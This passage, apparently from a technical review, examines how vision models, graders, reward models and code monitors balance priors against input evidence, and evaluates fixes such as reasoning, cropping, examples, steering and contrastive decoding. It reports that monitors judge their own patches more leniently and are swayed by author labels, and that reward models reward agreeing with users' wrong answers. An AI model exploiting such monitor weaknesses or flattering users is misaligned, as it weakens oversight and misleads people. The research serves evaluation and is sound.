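Reasoning helped only a little with counting. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched on reasoning mode in four open-weight models, accuracy on edited images rose an average of 3.8 points in the multiple-choice test and 4.6 points in the open-ended one. They ran the test once and used random sampling only in the reasoning runs, so the true effect could be somewhat larger or smaller.

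Some graders improved far more with reasoning. In tests by Lee and colleagues on science questions with randomly swapped keys, the accuracy gap was 49.3 points for Qwen-3-30B and 13.8 points for its reasoning version. The reasoning version accepted 94.4% of the candidates that matched a swapped key, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary version.

The difference is probably because a grader's evidence is already text, so the grader can copy the answer key and the candidate answer into its reasoning and compare them. A vision model first has to extract the count from the picture, and if it starts by wrongly writing that the horse has four legs, the rest of its reasoning relies on that error. In the coin-toss experiment, where the counts also came from text, models weighed evidence more accurately after writing the counts out.

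If this explanation is right, reasoning should help vision models more when it makes them record what they see piece by piece. The small model Moondream-2B, which marked the position of each leg, counted far better than the leading models in the study by Vo and colleagues. This evidence is only suggestive, because Moondream's developers had trained it to count this way.

Reasoning does not reliably help graders either. When GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning, its gap on science questions with random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points, because writing out its reasoning let it argue that the answer key was wrong. With plausible swaps, the same prompt reduced the gap on every dataset. Taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts made little difference for random swaps, which suggests that the errors were consistent rather than accidental.

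The two Qwen versions also differ in their training, so the improvement may not come from the reasoning text alone. The size of the gap can also be misleading. The ordinary and reasoning versions of the smaller Qwen-3-4B made completely different errors, even though their gaps were similar, at 44.3 and 40.0 points.

| Qwen-3-4B on science questions, random swaps | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
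|---|---|---|
| Accepted candidates that matched the swapped key | 18.3% | 92.7% |
| Rejected true answers that contradicted the key | 91.2% | 24.0% |

The ordinary version seems to have required an answer to be both true and in agreement with the key, as GPT-4o did, while the reasoning version seems to have accepted an answer that met either condition. The grader went from failing nearly everyone to passing nearly everyone, and a developer who looked only at the gap would miss this change.

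For monitors that judge their own actions, Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning.

### Changing what the system sees

In *CounterCount*, blurring everything except the counted parts made the animal harder to recognise and raised accuracy as much as the warning did.

Wang and colleagues had more success by blocking information inside the model. They used an interpretability tool to find the visual tokens that represented the familiar object, such as "peacock", and kept the model from using those tokens when it answered. On a mixture of ordinary and altered images, this raised counting accuracy by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4 31B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less, so the gain did not come only from giving the model less to process. The method requires access to the model's internals, so people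 who use a closed model through an API can't use it.

Enlarging the relevant part of the image is less reliable. In PriVE-Tools, an extension of PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues gave models cropped or zoomed views of the altered region, and for some subjects also a box or outline around it. These views contained no text and did not reveal the answer. The table shows how accuracy on altered images changed with the cropped or zoomed view, whichever worked better for each model.

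| Model | Better view | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in usual answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | zoom | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| GPT-5 | crop | +4.5 | −4.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | zoom | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | zoom | −0.7 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | zoom | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | crop | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | zoom | −5.2 | +6.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | crop | −5.7 | −2.8 |

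The two closed models benefited and the open-weight ones mostly did not, even though the table shows the better of two results for each model. The test also used views placed around regions already known to be altered. A real system would have to find those regions itself, so it would probably do worse.

In PriVE, the views helped with the colours and shapes of common objects, where cropping raised average accuracy by 4.4 points. For counting, even the best view lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. This seems to conflict with *CounterCount*, where blurring helped, but the studies used different models, and the PriVE prompts include a statement of what is usual before the question. The model also still has to count correctly when it is given a closer view.

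Showing the ordinary and altered images side by side worked better than zooming for most models. Seven of the eight improved, with gains of 7.8 points for GPT-5 and 11.4 for Gemma-3-27B, but Gemma-3-12B lost 8.0 points. The method has limited use outside experiments because users rarely have a matching normal picture of the object.

For monitors, the equivalent fix is to hide who wrote something or how it was produced. In tests by Khullar and colleagues, moving a patch to a new conversation helped GPT-5 judge its own work, but changing only the stated author had little effect. Deleting the author's name is therefore not enough if the patch stays in the same conversation.

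By contrast, labels such as "junior developer" considerably changed the verdicts of open-weight models. Removing such labels before a security review is a sensible proposal, but the comparison between the two labels does not show how accurate the models would be with neither label.

Whether to hide a supplied answer from a monitor depends on how often the answer is wrong. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, monitors caught more of the flawed solutions when given no answer than when given a false one, but fewer than when given the true one.

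A grader could similarly receive the answer key and the candidate answer without the question, which would give it less reason to come up with its own answer. This is also only a proposal, and it would probably not be enough when the candidate answer is a full sentence, because a sentence that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy still states the false claim.

### Examples in the prompt

Worked examples produced some of the largest gains for vision models. Wang and colleagues showed models up to 32 images with questions and correct answers before asking about a new image. The examples might include a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot before a question about a three-legged peacock. The tests covered counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces and the relative positions of objects.

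With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 points on images that contradicted its prior and 2.9 on ordinary images. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on the contradictory images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, scores on both kinds of image should have risen about equally. Models of similar size from four other families also improved.

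The smaller models gained less, and some got worse. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 11.5 points on altered images that tested an object's direction. Shuffling the labels in the examples hardly affected small models, so they seem to have learned little from the examples' content.

The examples may work partly by changing what the model expects. The prompts balanced ordinary and altered images where possible, and seeing so many animals with the wrong number of legs gives a model good reason to expect that the next one may be unusual too. In the formula, this would lower the prior odds for four legs without necessarily changing the weight on the evidence. The lower prior odds would also explain why the 32-billion and 235-billion models lost 6 to 7 points when counting legs in ordinary images.

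Examples did not make up for a missing skill. They helped less with animals that had four or five visible legs than with those that had fewer. When the task was to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior was involved, examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others.

Examples also did little for graders. Those that Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o included swapped keys, but with random swaps the gap rose from 48.7 to 49.2 points on science questions and fell only slightly on the other datasets. With plausible swaps, it grew on every dataset. The two studies used different models and different examples, so they do not show that graders in general cannot learn from examples. But GPT-4o could already compare an answer with a key, and the examples did not stop it from overruling the key.

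### Fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning can teach a model when to use its input and when to ignore it, but how much it helps depends on the task. Li and colleagues trained vision models with opposite instructions, to use the image or to ignore it. The share of pairs in which both answers were correct reached almost 80% for the one kind of conflict used in training, and also for colour. It stayed much lower for counting and barely rose for judging weight. A model can learn to report a visible colour on request, but to judge weight it has to work out which of two objects on a balance is heavier.

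Adjusting a single learned direction in the original models' activations helped less overall, but it made them better at ignoring the image when that was the aim, from 68.9% to 77.6%. Someone still has to choose whether to make a model follow the image or its prior, because the adjustment doesn't determine which is more trustworthy.

Lee and colleagues propose similar training for graders, using examples where the grader must set its own knowledge aside to reach the right verdict, but they have not tested it. In *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision*, related training helped language models follow passages that conflicted with their own knowledge.

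The training examples need to include cases where the input should not decide the answer. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a vision model only on questions paired with the right images, it answered those questions better but described blank and unrelated images far more often. A grader trained only on false keys might learn to accept any claim in the prompt, including a candidate's claim that the key has changed. For the date problem, Google DeepMind found that replacing the harmful training responses worked much better than deleting them.

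### Contrastive decoding

*Contrastive decoding* compares a model's answer with the one it would give without good evidence, then favours whatever the evidence made more likely. Li and colleagues cite a version for images, *visual contrastive decoding*, which Leng and colleagues published in 2024 to stop models from reporting objects that are not there. The model processes the question twice, once with the image and once with a copy obscured by random noise. For each possible next word, the method calculates

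new score = (1 + λ) × score with image − λ × score with noisy image

The score is the logarithm of the word's probability plus a constant that is the same for every word. The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and at λ = 0 nothing changes.

Take the horse example again, where positive numbers favour five legs. The prior contributes −4, and a model that gives the clear image half its proper weight adds +3, for a sum of −1. If the noise hides the legs completely, the second run gives −4. With λ = 1, the new score is

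2 × (−1) − 1 × (−4) = +2

The answer changes from four to five. The odds in favor of five are now 100 to 1, the same as full weight on the image would have given. In general, if the noisy image leaves only the prior, the method multiplies the weight *a* on the image by 1 + λ.

| Case | With image | With noisy image | New score, λ = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image, half weight | −1 | −4 | +2 | five, now correct |
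| Blurred photograph, full weight | −2 | −4 | 0 | undecided, should be four |
| No image supplied | −4 | −4 | −4 | four, unchanged |

The method can overcorrect. With the blurred photograph, a model that already weighed the faint shadow correctly now gives it twice the weight it deserves, and with λ above 1 the model would answer five. The method also cannot correct a description of a missing image (last row), because the two runs don't differ and it has nothing to amplify.

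Visual contrastive decoding also discards words that were very unlikely before the correction, since the subtraction could otherwise promote nonsense. This can remove the right answer when the prior is strong. In the example, "five" starts out a tenth as probable as "four", so a cut-off higher than a tenth of the probability of "four" would exclude it.

DoLa (2024) compares the scores from a model's later layers with those from its earlier layers, so it does not need a second image. Nullu (2025) and HulluEdit (2026) edit particular directions inside the language model, mainly to stop vision models from mentioning objects that aren't in the image.

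One could apply the same calculation to a reward model by scoring each answer with and without the question. Part of the score, *s*, depends on the answer alone, and the rest, *m*, depends on how well the answer matches the question. If deleting the question left only *s*, the correction would keep *s* and multiply *m* by 1 + λ. This proposal is untested, and it would work less well for answers that restate their question, because deleting the question would then remove little information.

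### Removing a bias from a reward model

For reward models, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a correction that needs no retraining. They give a reward model pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as a direct answer and the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure". The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. The correction then removes that direction from the activations of every answer before the model calculates its score:

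new vector = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

This is the formula for steering a vision model with the constant *c* set to 0. Steering sets the component to a chosen value, while this correction is meant to make the score independent of it.

The researchers tested five reward models and found that the correction reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. To measure length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a much longer correct answer. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length.

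An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the old preference and gone too far. The same correction reduced both biases. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length bias was not the main limit on these reward models' accuracy.

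The bias against uncertainty was more serious. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced the drop for every model. General performance changed little, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 staying at 70.1% after the uncertainty correction and falling to 69.3% after the length correction.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information, so the same fix at the same strength can help one reward model and harm another. The researchers attached statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the statement each reward model preferred and whether the model could identify the correct answer. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for a model built from Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for one built from Llama. Half the correction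 left the Llama-based model's correlation almost unchanged.

Agreement with the user was hard to correct. On questions that the five reward models could answer correctly by themselves, they preferred to agree with a user who suggested a wrong answer 24–63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models as hard to correct, because style is closely tied to content.

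### When one bias replaces another

Fein and colleagues point out that the misleading features in preference data correlate with quality and with each other, so correcting for one feature may redirect a bias instead of removing it.

An invented example shows how this happens in training. Suppose that people's ratings rise by 1 point for each standard deviation of extra length, and that headings have no effect of their own. Longer answers tend to have more headings (a correlation of 0.6). Developers stop the reward model from using length but keep the same ratings. If headings are the only other feature available, the model that best predicts the ratings adds 0.6 points for each standard deviation of extra headings.

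A test that changed only the length of an answer would find no bias in the new model. But a language model trained on its scores would learn to add headings. The developers would need to test features they had not tried to correct.

The correction by Fein and colleagues does not retrain the reward model, so it avoids this shift. A language model trained on the corrected scores could still exploit any biases that remain. The researchers also removed several directions at once, which left average accuracy at 69.3% but addressed only the biases they knew about.

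A fix can replace one kind of error with another in other systems too. When Sun and colleagues gave InternVL3.5-38B a cropped view, it gave the usual answer 2.8 points less often, but its accuracy fell by 5.7 points because more of its answers were unclear or irrelevant. Counting only the usual answers would make cropping look like an improvement.

### Why a weaker prior makes a system easier to fool

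A fix that weakens the prior or gives the evidence more weight makes the input more likely to determine the answer, whether the input is true or false. Suppose again that the question is whether a real horse with five legs stood in front of the camera. The prior contributes −4, and because one in a thousand pictures of ordinary horses is edited, even a sharp picture contributes at most +3. The sum is at most −1, so the system correctly rates the horse as unlikely to have existed. If a fix raises the weight on the picture to 1.5, the sum can reach +0.5, and the system then gives odds of about 3 to 1 that the horse was real.

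Experiments with text show a similar trade-off. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models repeated a document's false claims more often when told to use only the document than when told to use their own knowledge. Telling a model to use only the document is right for a grader with an unusual answer key, but with an assistant that reads web pages, it would let anyone who can edit a page choose the assistant's answer.

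The opposite fix also has a drawback. The method in *Don't Pick a Winner* resisted false documents, but it did worse than simply reading the documents when at least half of them were true. How much a system should rely on its input depends on where the input comes from, so a developer cannot choose one setting for all uses.

Fixes that improve the evidence largely avoid this trade-off. Gemini 3 accepted that the year was 2025 once it could search the web, and search results are harder for a user to forge than screenshots. A record of where a photograph came from can also justify trusting it more. These fixes increase the likelihood ratio in the formula and leave the weight at 1. Training with both instructions, as in the study by Li and colleagues, is also less risky than training a model to always follow the image, as long as the instruction comes from someone the model should obey.

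### A test for any fix

A useful test would therefore measure a system's performance on three kinds of case, before and after the fix. In an *agreement case*, the prior and the evidence support the same answer. In a *conflict case*, they support different answers, and the system should follow the evidence. In a *false-evidence case*, the input supports a wrong answer, but the system has enough information to reject it. The table gives possible cases for five systems.

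| System | Agreement | Conflict | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | count the legs of an ordinary horse | count the legs in an edited picture | say how many legs the real horse had, given a record of the edit |
| Grader | mark by an ordinary key | mark by a key that contradicts common knowledge | mark a candidate that falsely claims the key has changed |
| Reward model | rank answers when the request fits its usual taste | rank answers when the request calls for another style | rank answers after the user suggests a wrong one |
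| Monitor | judge a sound solution with an ordinary method | judge a sound solution that looks suspicious | judge a flawed solution whose author claims it has been checked |
| Assistant | answer with a date within its training period | answer after a search shows a later date | answer after a user's forged article contradicts the search |

The false-evidence cases must contain some sign that the input is unreliable or that the task does not call for following it. Otherwise they could look exactly like conflict cases, and no system could get both right except by luck. The sign should vary between cases, because if every forged article came from the same website, a system could pass by learning to distrust that site.

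A system should get credit for a set of three related cases only if it gets all three right. This rule extends the paired score of Li and colleagues, which requires a model to follow the image under one instruction and ignore it under another. A system that always follows its input would fail the false-evidence case in every set, and one that always follows its prior would fail the conflict case, so both would score zero. For systems that describe images or activations, the test should also include inputs with the evidence removed.

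Developers should report the three separate scores too, because they need them to estimate how a fix would affect ordinary use. The counting results of Wang and colleagues show why. With 16 examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL 32B gained 32.6 points on altered images and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. If a share *x* of the images in use were altered, the overall change would be

32.6*x* − 7.0(1 − *x*)

This is positive only if *x* is above about 18%. Animals with an unusual number of legs are much rarer than that in real photographs, so the examples would make the model wrong more often overall, despite the large gain on altered images. A developer might still accept the loss if the unusual cases matter most, for instance when a vet uses the model to look for abnormalities.
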